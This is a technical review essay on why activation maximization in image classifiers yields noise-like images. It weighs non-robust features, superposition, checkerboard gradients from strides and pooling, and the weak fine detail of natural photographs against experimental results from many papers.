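Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial changes that contain nothing useful. Each step follows one gradient that moves the target network towards the wrong class and another that keeps ten separately trained networks on the right class. This should cancel whatever the networks have in common and leave only the target network's weaknesses. The attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. Nakkiran then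 repeated the relabelling experiment, using a fixed rule to assign the wrong labels. Training on the standard attack's images gave 23.7% accuracy on real photographs, and training on the new ones gave 2.5%. The network trained on the new images had mostly learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

A second construction by Nakkiran shows that fitting wrong labels can create such weaknesses. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier solves this task and withstands changes of 0.9 per pixel. But a deep network trained until it had memorized 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. The data have no faint clues to exploit, so the fragility came entirely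 from fitting the wrong labels.

The original team accepted these findings in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They had meant only that useful features exist and that removing the bugs would not remove the vulnerability, not that every adversarial example relies on such features. They also thought the first construction supported their view, because the changes that failed to fool other networks also taught a new network nothing. In their own tests on five architectures, the better an architecture learned from the relabelled images, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network also fooled it.

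The exchange suggests that unregularized activation maximization produces a mixture of what the network shares with others and weaknesses specific to that network. Nakkiran's method cancels the shared part, but plain gradient ascent cancels neither, so both should end up in the image. The proportions are unknown, though measuring how strongly the finished image activates the same class in other networks would give a rough indication.

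### What the useful patterns might look like

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh also looked for non-robust features directly, by breaking CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs down into the linear patterns along which they vary and measuring how useful and how robust each pattern is. High-frequency patterns were both less useful and less robust than low-frequency ones, and no single pattern was both very useful and non-robust. But adding up many non-robust patterns, each with the sign that agrees with the label, did give a useful, non-robust feature, with the same structure as in the toy task.

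Goh also found a flaw in the definition. A mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one counts as useful and non-robust, although only the robust part makes it useful. If adversarial changes affected only the useless part of such mixtures, training on the fixed-rule images could not have led to 43.7% accuracy, so mixtures do not fully explain that result. They could still account for some of the noise in an optimized image, which would then contain useless, fragile features mixed with useful ones.

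*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small but highly predictive parts of visible things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to hidden regularities of the dataset. If so, the optimized image should contain scraps of recognizable parts. This fits the small local patterns that Nguyen and colleagues described scattered over the picture, but it fits the finest static less well.

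The status of these features is still open. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should be called features, arguing that a network should also be able to learn good general representations of images from a truly useful feature alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts the idea of such features but distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights and don't directly use any feature of the data.

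### Features that share directions

Some recent work explores whether the noise comes from how a network stores features. A layer that outputs n numbers can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than n features, which is called superposition, some of their directions must overlap, so activating one feature also slightly activates others.

Suppose a layer uses two numbers to represent dogs, grass and balls. A dog produces the output (1, 0), grass produces (0.5, 0.87), and a ball produces (0.5, −0.87). The next layer detects dogs by taking the first number and subtracting a threshold of 0.5, so that grass alone or a ball alone gives zero. This works well as long as photographs rarely show a ball on grass. When one does, the outputs for grass and ball add up to (1, 0), the same as the output for a dog, so no later layer can distinguish a ball on grass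 from a dog.

With more features, the overlaps are smaller but far more numerous. If 100 features share 20 dimensions as evenly as possible, two of them typically overlap by about 0.2, with either sign. Without a threshold, the reading for one feature has a derivative of 1 with respect to that feature and roughly ±0.2 with respect to each of the other 99. The squares of these derivatives add up to 5, of which the chosen feature contributes 1. So when gradient ascent raises the reading, only a fifth of the increase comes from the feature the unit is supposed to detect, and the rest comes from small changes in 99 unrelated features.

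On this account, the optimized image would instead be full of patterns that the network uses on real photographs, but mostly to recognize other things.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first tested the link between superposition and adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper's claims about whether this matters in practice were cautious. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

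The experiments used artificial networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and controlled superposition by changing how often each feature occurs in the data. Rare features lead to more superposition because they seldom occur together. Vulnerability to adversarial attacks rose with superposition, apart from one dip where features formed opposite pairs. Reducing vulnerability through adversarial training also reduced superposition, leaving fewer features per dimension.

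They then tested ResNet18, a convolutional network, on ImageNet. Nobody can count the features of a real network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of robust networks more accurately than that of standard ones, which suggests that features overlap less in robust networks. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary photograph activated 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, and a photograph altered by a many-step attack activated 351. A single-step attack hardly changed the number in that stage (128) but raised it in earlier layers.

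We would expect the jump from 126 to 351 if the attack activates many unrelated features. Gorton and Lewis use this to explain why adversarial changes look noisy, and add that an attacker can exploit the overlaps between features again at every layer. But the autoencoder's error is only an indirect measure of superposition, and they could not change superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness would change too.

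Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted adversarial attacks on a linear network. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network passes this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. They calculated the most effective change to the input from the overlaps between the class directions, and compared it with the change that a gradient-based attack found. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

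These attacks look arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know how the class directions overlap. With seven classes in two dimensions, turning an example of one class into another also slightly raises or lowers the evidence for the remaining classes, by amounts set by the angles between their directions.

Vision transformers matched the prediction less closely. Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer just before the class scores of transformers trained on CIFAR-10, and compared each attack's effect on the uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The attacks that succeeded with ten dimensions must have relied mostly on something other than overlaps between the class directions, which could be overlaps in earlier layers or non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues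 therefore describe superposition as sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not as necessary.

The superposition account has an advantage for activation maximization because it also applies to units in the middle of a network, which have no label to predict. It explains why an optimized image should be a jumble, but not, by itself, why the jumble is so fine-grained. An image that combines small amounts of grass and balls should still have their textures, unless the search also replaces those textures with patterns that activate the lower layers more easily.

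### Do optimized images activate the same units as photographs?

If an optimized image only exaggerated the clues that a network uses on photographs, it should activate much the same units as a photograph of the class, but more strongly. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) compared the activations from both kinds of image in Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet).

They optimized ten images for each of ten class scores and recorded the activity of every layer. For each layer, they ranked the activations and calculated how well the ranking for an optimized image agreed with the ranking for a photograph of the same class. They scaled this agreement so that 1 matches two photographs of the same class and 0 matches photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the optimized images scored around 0. In those layers, the activations for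 an optimized "cat" image resembled those for a cat photograph about as closely as the activations for a pizza photograph did. The similarity rose only in the last third, and it has to rise at some point because the search maximizes the final score.

This does not happen with unfamiliar images in general. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the scale with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still agreed with each other much better than the optimized images did with ImageNet photographs.

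Optimized images differ enough from photographs that a network can be built to make activation maximization misleading. The team trained a small detector that told the two apart with 99.49% accuracy and built it into Inception-V1. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while activation maximization produced an unrelated image for it. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An image that maximizes a unit therefore need not show what the unit does on ordinary input, although ordinary networks aren't built to deceive in this way.

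However, all the images in the layer comparison were regularized. Geirhos and colleagues made them with a standard software library that randomly shifts, scales and rotates the image during the search. They switched these transformations off in only one experiment, where the images looked substantially different and the detector recognized them just as reliably. So the finding that optimized images take a different path through the network was shown only for regularized images, not for raw noise.

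The raw noise probably comes no closer to the activity that photographs cause than images made with the transformations do, because the transformations are meant to push the search towards more natural pictures. Repeating the comparison without them would test this inference. Even a score of 0 would not prove that the noise contains nothing the network uses on photographs. The comparison covers the activity of a whole layer, so patterns that the network does use could be hard to detect among hundreds of unrelated features that the search has also activated.

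## How do strides and pooling put checkerboards into the gradient?

Strided convolutions and pooling explain why the noise is so fine-grained more directly than weak clues or overlapping features do. Olah and colleagues suspected these operations in 2017, and pictures in *Feature Visualization* show a checkerboard forming in the size of the gradient each time backpropagation passes through one of them. The cause is simple enough to work out by hand.

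### Running a convolution backwards

Take a row of pixels x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and a filter with three weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. With a stride of 2, the filter moves two pixels between one output and the next:

y₀ = w₁x₀ + w₂x₁ + w₃x₂

y₁ = w₁x₂ + w₂x₃ + w₃x₄

y₂ = w₁x₄ + w₂x₅ + w₃x₆

Backpropagation gives this layer one number per output, g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on, which measures how fast the unit's value rises with that output. By the chain rule, a pixel's derivative is the sum of these numbers over every output the pixel went into, each multiplied by the pixel's weight in that output. Pixel x₂ went into both y₀ and y₁, so its derivative is w₃g₀ + w₁g₁. Pixel x₃ went only into y₁, so its derivative is w₂g₁.

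The forward pass combines three pixels into one output, and the backward pass spreads each output's gradient over the same three pixels, adding the results where they overlap. This backward operation is called a transposed convolution because its matrix is the transpose of the forward one. Many image generators also use it as an ordinary layer, often called "deconvolution", to enlarge a map.

If all the weights and incoming gradients equal 1, the pixels away from the edges receive gradients of 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. With a stride of 1, they would all receive 3. In two dimensions, a 3 × 3 filter with a stride of 2 produces the alternating pattern along both axes, and the values multiply. Each 2 × 2 block of pixels then receives 4 and 2 in its upper row and 2 and 1 in its lower row. One pixel gets four times as much gradient as its diagonal neighbour, although nothing in the image distinguishes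 them.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, called this uneven overlap and noted that it occurs whenever the filter's width is not divisible by the stride. They mainly wanted to explain the faint checkerboards in pictures from image generators. A generator with transposed convolutions in its last two layers produced patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. The four-pixel pattern disappeared when only the last layer used a transposed convolution, and the two-pixel pattern also disappeared when they replaced all the transposed convolutions with resizing followed by an ordinary convolution. The patterns were present before training, when the generator's weights were random.

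A classifier's backward pass repeats this operation at every strided layer, and the patterns can compound. Two consecutive layers like the one above turn a constant gradient into 3, 2, 3, 1, repeating every four pixels. In two dimensions, the largest value is nine times the smallest. Wider filters reduce the unevenness. GoogLeNet's first layer has filters seven pixels wide with a stride of 2, which gives counts that alternate between 4 and 3 in one dimension and a ratio of 16 to 9 between the largest and smallest in two.

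### When the weights cancel the pattern

Trained filters don't have equal weights. For a constant incoming gradient, the even pixels receive w₁ + w₃ and the odd ones receive w₂, so weights of 1, 2, 1 give every pixel the same value and the pattern vanishes. If the incoming gradient varies gradually, these weights interpolate between its values, so the result is also smooth.

Conversely, the gradient can be uneven even when the filter covers every pixel equally often. A filter two pixels wide with a stride of 2 uses each pixel once, but if its weights are 1 and −1, the pixels receive gradients of 1, −1, 1, −1, which is the highest frequency an image can have. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-dimensional example with a 2 × 2 filter that has three weights of 1 and one of −1. In a 16 × 16 image, one pixel in each 2 × 2 block then gets a gradient of −1 and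 the rest get 1.

The weights −1, 2, −1, which detect thin lines, show most clearly what the stride does. With a stride of 1 and a constant incoming gradient, the contributions cancel at every pixel. With a stride of 2, the pixels receive −2, 2, −2, 2. A convolution with a stride of 1 can only strengthen or weaken frequencies that the incoming gradient already contains. A stride of 2 adds new ones, because the backward pass in effect inserts a zero after each incoming value before it applies the filter. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 is the sum of a constant 0.5 and a wave that alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, and the weights determine how much of that wave survives. (So when Szokalski and Modrzejewski write that each convolutional block contributes checkerboards to the gradient, this should apply only to blocks that change the resolution.)

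Training could in principle find weights that cancel the pattern, but Odena and colleagues found that this is difficult for image generators, because it takes a delicate balance across many channels and rules out many otherwise useful filters. Generators with even overlap still often learned filters that left a milder checkerboard. Ordinary classifier training doesn't directly penalize an uneven input gradient, whereas generator training does penalize checkerboards in the pictures. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) adds that uneven gradients also affect the filters during training, and proposes a fixed smoothing layer to prevent this.

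The extreme case is a 1 × 1 filter with a stride of 2. It reads only one pixel in four, so the other three get no gradient from it. *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) points out that ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain such filters. In these networks the filter sits on a shortcut around a block of larger filters, so the skipped pixels can still get some gradient through the block.

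Backpropagation computes these uneven gradients correctly. With equal weights, the outputs in the first example add up to x₀ + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄ and so on, so raising x₂ raises the total twice as fast as raising x₃. The network is more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours only because of where the grid falls. Odena and colleagues thought this might make adversarial examples worse but did not investigate it.

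### Max pooling and average pooling

Suppose a 2 × 2 pooling window contains the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the gradient with respect to its output is 1. Max pooling outputs the 0.9, so that position gets the whole gradient and the other three get 0. Average pooling weights all four values equally, so each position gets 0.25.

If every window receives the same gradient, average pooling passes down a uniform gradient, while max pooling passes down one spike per window. With 2×2 windows, three quarters of the power of the max-pooling gradient lies in differences between positions in the same window. The spikes' positions depend on the image, so they are scattered irregularly instead of forming a regular grid. Odena and colleagues saw both regular and less organized patterns in optimized images, and attributed the less organized ones to max pooling.

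*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) splits max pooling into two operations. The first takes the maximum around every position, and the second keeps only every second result. The second operation causes aliasing. For example, keeping every second value of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 0, 0, 0, the same result as for a flat signal of zeros. A fine pattern can therefore have the same effect on the next layer as a coarse one. Conversely, the backward pass through this operation turns a flat gradient into a fine pattern. The usual remedy is to blur the map before discarding values, for instance with weights of ¼, ½, ¼, which turn 0, 1, 0, 1 into a constant 0.5.

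The blur doesn't help with the first operation, though. Even at a stride of 1, max pooling sends each window's gradient to a single position, and a large value can be the maximum of several overlapping windows and receive the gradient from all of them. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) treats this selection as irregular sampling, with one value representing each neighbourhood, and adds a second blur to reduce its effect.

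### Why the pattern builds up

A faint checkerboard can add up over the steps until it dominates the finished image, as can any pattern that the gradients share. Suppose each gradient contains an alternating pattern of +0.1 and −0.1, plus random variation that differs from step to step and has a standard deviation of 1. The pattern is hard to see in one gradient, but after T steps it has grown to 0.1·T, while the random part has grown only to about √T. The two are equal after 100 steps, and after 1,000 steps the pattern is at 100 and the random part is at about 32.

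This requires the pattern to keep the same sign at each pixel. That is plausible for strided convolutions because the grid and the weights are fixed and the gradient from later layers often changes gradually. The spikes from max pooling can move as the image changes, but many probably stay in place, because if a step raises the value at a selected position, max pooling is likely to select that position again.

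Shifting the image by a random number of pixels before each step should break up the pattern. Half of the time, the gradient pattern 2, 1, 2, 1 lands on the image as 1, 2, 1, 2, and the two versions add up to 3 at every pixel. In the numerical example, the alternating part would then reach only about 3 after 1,000 steps, rather than 100. Patterns from deeper layers repeat over longer distances, so they need larger shifts.

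Odena and colleagues tried this with DeepDream, a method that changes an image to strengthen whatever a layer already responds to in it. The image had severe artifacts when they applied the network at the same position in every step, and weaker ones when they changed the position each time. They credit Mike Tyka with first noticing the connection. Olah and colleagues later found that even small random transformations of this sort were very effective with GoogLeNet.

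The DeepDream test is more relevant here than most of the evidence because it used finished images, but they were compared only by eye. Shifting the image also suppresses other adversarial patterns that depend on exact alignment, because a fine pattern then has to excite the layer at several positions. The result is therefore consistent with checkerboards building up, but also with other explanations.

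### Following the gradient through a network

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured how much high-frequency content each layer adds to the gradient in *Saliency Strikes Back*. They studied attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a network's prediction. The simplest is the input gradient itself. They split each map into waves of different spatial frequencies, averaged the strength of the waves over all orientations, and fitted a straight line to strength against frequency. A steeply negative slope means high frequencies are weak, and a slope near zero means the map has a lot of fine detail.

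They then followed the gradient from the prediction back to the image in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The slope jumped towards zero at each downsampling step and stayed fairly level in the layers between. VGG16, an older network that shrinks its maps only by max pooling, also showed a jump at each pooling layer, while its convolutions tended to smooth the gradient again. (The slopes are comparable only between layers of the same resolution.)

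An untrained ResNet50 had much the same frequency profile as the trained one, and an untrained VGG16 had slightly more high-frequency content than its trained version. A network with random weights has learned no clues about dogs or frogs and no features that could overlap, so a good part of the fine detail in the gradient must come from the architecture alone. Neither of the explanations based on learned features would have predicted this.

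Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the high-frequency content of the gradient in both ResNet50 and VGG16. In ResNet50, Muzellec and colleagues also replaced the strided convolutions, so we can't tell which change mattered more. VGG16 has no strided convolutions, so its comparison is cleaner. Its gradient had even less high-frequency power just below an average-pooling layer than below a convolution.

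They also varied the stride of the max pooling in VGG16. A stride of 1 added less high-frequency content than a stride of 2, as expected if discarding values causes part of the effect. Raising the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference. This could still fit the explanation, because a stride of 4 also adds waves with a period of four pixels, so some of the extra power is below the highest frequency.

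An earlier result seems to conflict with the emphasis on max pooling. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) added a max-pooling layer to an untrained three-layer network, and the plain gradient map for a picture of a cat looked essentially unchanged. Comparing the maps for one image by eye could easily miss a change that a frequency measurement would detect, and one pooling layer has less effect than five. Still, downsampling is unlikely to be the only source of fine detail. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) offers a proof that taking a gradient itself amplifies high frequencies.

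*Smooth Deep Saliency* roughly estimates how much of the variation comes from strides. Herdt and colleagues changed the backward pass of each strided convolution to average four copies of the gradient, shifted by zero or one pixel in each direction. This turns the 4, 2, 2, 1 pattern into a constant 2.25. The visible checkerboards in the hidden layers disappeared, and total variation (the sum of the differences between neighbouring values, here adjusted for scale) fell by 13.2% in ResNet50 and 18.7% in ResNet34. It also fell by 18.7% in an adversarially trained ResNet50, so robust networks have these checkerboards too.

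Most of the variation between neighbouring values therefore remained. Some of it must be legitimate, because a gradient that outlines an object also has edges. The measurement also covers only gradients at hidden layers, with the first downsampling step left unchanged, so the remaining share could be different at the pixels. Still, given these numbers, the regular checkerboard from strided convolutions probably doesn't account for most of the noise.

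### Vision transformers

Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether removing high frequencies from the gradient improves attribution maps. They scored each map by its faithfulness. A map is faithful if removing the pixels it ranks highest from the image quickly lowers the predicted probability, and adding them to a blank image quickly raises it. For each combination of network and attribution method, they chose the cutoff frequency that scored highest on a separate set of images.

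| Network | Faithfulness of the plain gradient map | After filtering | Average gain over seven gradient-based methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| ConvNeXt | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Vision transformer | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

They attribute the weaker benefit for the vision transformer to its lack of max pooling and strides. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, also has no max pooling, and it shrinks its maps with strided convolutions whose width equals their stride, so the overlap is even. Filtering still helped it almost as much as it helped ResNet50.

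A vision transformer technically has a stride, because cutting an image into patches and multiplying each patch by the same weights is a convolution whose stride equals the patch width, often 16 pixels. Each pixel belongs to only one patch and is multiplied by the weights for its position in that patch, so a constant gradient from the next layer produces a pattern that repeats with every patch. The weights determine how fine that pattern is. A standard vision transformer doesn't shrink its maps again after this first step.

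Transformers limit how much strides and pooling can explain. Fort and Whitaker's CLIP transformers also produced noise, although they have no max pooling and no series of strided layers to compound the checkerboards. Muzellec and colleagues themselves suggest that a different mechanism may be at work in transformers.

More recent work on attribution has mostly adopted the explanation without retesting it. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) accepts that max pooling and strides are the main cause of the noise, but objects that the filter uses the same cutoff for every image and can only suppress high frequencies, some of which carry edges and other real detail. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) cites the pooling explanation as likely and adds the filter to the gradient-based methods in its comparison.

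### Can one ignore the high frequencies in a gradient?

Muzellec and colleagues also argue that the high frequencies carry no useful information. For a small change ε to the image x, a network's output f should satisfy

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f(x)

where ∇f(x) is the input gradient. They removed high frequencies from the gradient, down to a very low cutoff, and measured how much worse the approximation became. The error stayed close to that of the full gradient. Replacing the gradient with zeros, with a shuffled copy of itself or with random noise gave much larger errors. They concluded that one can treat the high-frequency part as noise.

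Whether this holds for activation maximization depends on the direction of ε. The paper describes tests with different values of ε but doesn't specify that ε pointed along the gradient. Suppose the high-frequency part, h, makes up 80% of the gradient's power. Removing it changes the predicted effect of ε by h·ε. If ε is smooth and contains none of the frequencies in h, the change is exactly zero, because waves of different frequencies are orthogonal in pixel space. If ε is random noise on a 224 × 224 image, the change is typically about 0.2% of the rise that a step of the same length along the gradient would produce. If ε points along the gradient, the filtered gradient predicts only 20% of the rise.

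So a filtered gradient can approximate the network very well for most changes to an image but very badly for the change that gradient ascent makes. Discarding the high frequencies may be reasonable for an attribution map, but in activation maximization, adding them to the image does raise the unit's value, so gradient ascent adds them.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski weakened the gradient's high frequencies at every step of the search, and the pictures were better or equally good in nearly every comparison. But such a filter weakens high frequencies whatever their source, so this result doesn't show that strides or pooling caused them.

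### From one gradient to a finished image

The experiments that followed the gradient through a network examined single gradients, usually on a photograph, whereas a finished image results from hundreds of them. The most direct test would maximize the same unit in two networks that differ only in how they downsample their feature maps. Several experiments come fairly close, although each has a different objective.

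The oldest is by Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of learned representations*. They took two versions of a photograph, for example one shifted by eight pixels, and optimized a series of images between them so that the activity of VGG16's third pooling layer changed as little as possible along the way. The images had obvious aliasing artifacts. When they replaced max pooling with an operation that squares the values, blurs them over a 6 × 6 window and takes the square root, most of the artifacts disappeared. The blur prevents aliasing and also spreads the gradient over the whole window, which removes both problems of max pooling.

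Odena and colleagues ran a test with generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make images by following the gradients of a second network, the discriminator. Their generator had no built-in tendency for or against checkerboards. When the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, the generated images had strong artifacts that repeated every two pixels. The artifacts were very mild when the first layer was an ordinary convolution. The checkerboard in the gradient reached the images through the generator's weights rather than through direct changes to pixels.

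In 2023 experiments, Herdt and colleagues optimized the pixels directly, with no regularization except a function that kept their values between 0 and 1. They started from noise and looked for an image that produces the same activity in a hidden layer as a given photograph. They compared two untrained ResNet34s, an ordinary one and one that shrinks its maps by bilinear resizing, which averages neighbouring values. The image from the ordinary network was noisier, which they attribute to its strided convolutions. Because neither network had been trained, learned features can't explain the difference. But they show only one example image, and matching a whole layer constrains the image much more than maximizing a single unit does.

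They also reconstructed 500 animal photographs from the first stage of a trained ResNet50, then measured how closely each reconstruction's activity in other networks matched the original's. In a ResNet34, which also has strided convolutions, the unregularized reconstructions matched best, with an average similarity of 0.974, compared with 0.954 for images from a generator. In VGG19, which has no strided convolutions, they scored 0.722 and the generator's images 0.801. Some of what the search put into the images apparently raised the similarity only in networks with a similar architecture. VGG19 differs from the ResNets in other ways too, so strides may not fully explain the difference.

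Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested recognizability most carefully, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They too started from noise, and changed it until a chosen layer's activity matched its activity for a photograph, deliberately without regularization. People then sorted the images into 16 categories. For standard networks, images matched at the last layers often looked like noise, and people did little better than chance.

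One of the networks was a version of AlexNet modified to reduce aliasing. People found images matched at its intermediate layers far easier to recognize than those from the standard AlexNet, and other networks also recognized them better. The modified network's greater resistance to adversarial changes doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because a third version of AlexNet, with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex, was just as resistant, but its images were much harder for people to recognize.

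Reducing aliasing made little difference at the final layers. This result is more relevant to class scores because they come from the end of the network. If downsampling were the main reason images optimized for a class are unrecognizable, the modified AlexNet should have produced much better images at those layers too.

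## Why do high frequencies outweigh low ones in the optimized image?

Reducing aliasing made little difference to images matched at a network's last layers, so checkerboards are probably not the only reason fine detail dominates. Another reason, which has little to do with the network, is that fine detail is very weak in photographs. A search that changes all frequencies by similar amounts therefore barely alters an image's coarse structure but makes its fine detail unnaturally strong.

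### How weak fine detail is in photographs

Researchers have repeatedly found that power in photographs falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the number of cycles across the picture. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) dates the first reports of this to 1987 and cites one explanation, that photographs are collages of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) measured an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies in patches of a savanna photograph. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) found a slope close to −2 in another collection, over more than a tenfold range of frequencies. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes an experiment in which the physicist Daniel Ruderman reduced a set of grey images to pure black and white, and the exponent changed by only 0.01.

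Power is the square of amplitude, so amplitude falls as 1/f. Suppose the wave with one cycle across the picture typically has an amplitude of 100, in arbitrary units. Adding the same amount to every wave then has very different effects:

| Cycles across the picture | Typical amplitude | Adding 1 unit | Adding 100 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 1% of typical | 100% of typical |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 1,000% |
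| 100 | 1 | 100% | 10,000% |

If the input gradient has a flat spectrum (equal strength at every frequency), each step of gradient ascent adds about the same amount to every wave in the image. By the time the coarsest wave reaches its strength in a photograph, the wave with 100 cycles is 100 times as strong as it would be in a photograph.

There are also many more fine waves than coarse ones. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, only about 0.6% of the waves have 10 cycles or fewer. These coarse waves hold 0.6% of the power if the spectrum is flat, but about half of it in a photograph that follows the 1/f² rule.

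The frequency spectra of real gradients aren't exactly flat, but they seem much flatter than those of photographs. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that adversarial changes for a standard network were spread evenly over all frequencies. Such changes are "high-frequency" only compared with photographs.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured the gradient itself, averaging over 1,000 photographs per dataset. They added up its power in rings of waves with about the same frequency. Standard ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. Finer rings contain more waves, so if every wave had equal power, the totals would keep rising until 112 cycles. The peak in the middle therefore suggests that power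 per wave falls at higher frequencies. This weakens the effect in the table but doesn't remove it. If every ring had the same total, the gradient's amplitude would fall as 1/√f, and the wave with 100 cycles would still be 10 times too strong relative to the coarsest one.

### Steepest ascent depends on the measure of distance

The gradient is the direction of steepest ascent only when distance is Euclidean distance in pixel space. Under this measure, coarse and fine waves of equal amplitude count as equally large changes to the image. One could instead measure each wave relative to its typical amplitude in photographs.

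The amplitude of a wave with frequency f can be written as c = z/f, where z is the wave's strength relative to a photograph. Let g be the derivative of the unit's value with respect to c. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to z is g/f. Gradient ascent on z with step size ε therefore changes z by ε·g/f and c by ε·g/f², which is the ordinary gradient ascent step, ε·g, divided by f².

Suppose an image contains a coarse wave with 1 cycle across its width and a fine wave with 100. Raising the amplitude of either wave by 1 raises a unit's value by 1, and the search stops when that value reaches 10. Ordinary gradient ascent adds 5 to each amplitude, which is 5% of the typical amplitude for the coarse wave and 500% for the fine one. The rescaled search adds 9.999 to the coarse wave and 0.001 to the fine one, or 10% and 0.1% of their typical amplitudes. Both images excite the unit equally,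 but only the one from ordinary gradient ascent looks like noise.

*Feature Visualization* explains this technique, which the field of optimization calls preconditioning. It leaves the objective alone, so every image keeps its value and the maxima stay where they are. What changes is how fast the search moves in each direction and, if there are many local maxima, which of them it climbs. (A penalty on high frequencies does change the objective, because it lowers the value of some images.)

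Olah and colleagues compared three directions of ascent for the same objective. Measuring distance by the largest change to any single pixel, as many adversarial attacks do, produced stronger high frequencies than the ordinary gradient. The best step under that measure moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, which turns smooth waves in the gradient into square waves with sharp edges. Rescaling the frequencies to have equal energy in photographs and removing the correlations between colours produced weaker high frequencies than the ordinary gradient.

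The rescaled search produced much better-looking images in less time, although the team struggled to compare the two methods fairly. They also couldn't tell whether rescaling leads to a different maximum or just reaches the same one sooner. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it had not converged, but rescaling seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even without any other regularization. If the searches never converge in practice, their speed at each frequency determines the image, regardless of which maximum they would eventually reach.

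### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker gave the coarse frequencies a similar advantage when they drew volcanoes and winter streets with CLIP. Their method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, combines its components, from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels, as follows:

image = ½ + ½ · tanh(sum of all components, each enlarged to full size)

The tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. Each of the search's 100 steps uses 32 copies of the image, with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and averages the gradients of three CLIP models. The resulting image's power spectrum has a slope of about −2, like that of a photograph.

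The method was not trained on pictures of volcanoes, so the recognizable content in its volcano image has to come from the CLIP models. It also reconstructed the main elements and style of a photograph from the 512 numbers that CLIP computes for it. These models had no adversarial training, so the results are good evidence that the gradients of standard networks contain enough information to build a recognizable picture, and that plain gradient ascent obscures this information with something else.

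Fort and Whitaker's three pictures for one caption are weaker evidence that the balance of frequencies makes the difference. Optimizing the pixels directly gave adversarial patterns. Adding the shifts, the noise and the extra models gave some structure but no coherent scene, and the picture became coherent only when the components were added too. Fort and Whitaker don't show a picture made with the components alone, and they write that neither the components nor the shifts and noise are enough on their own.

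Averaging over three models could also help by cancelling weaknesses specific to one of them, but reportedly a single model is sufficient and the ensemble improves quality only marginally. Some CLIP models worked particularly badly for no obvious reason. The method also uses extra captions to steer the search, for instance away from "Optical Character Recognition" to keep written words out of the image.

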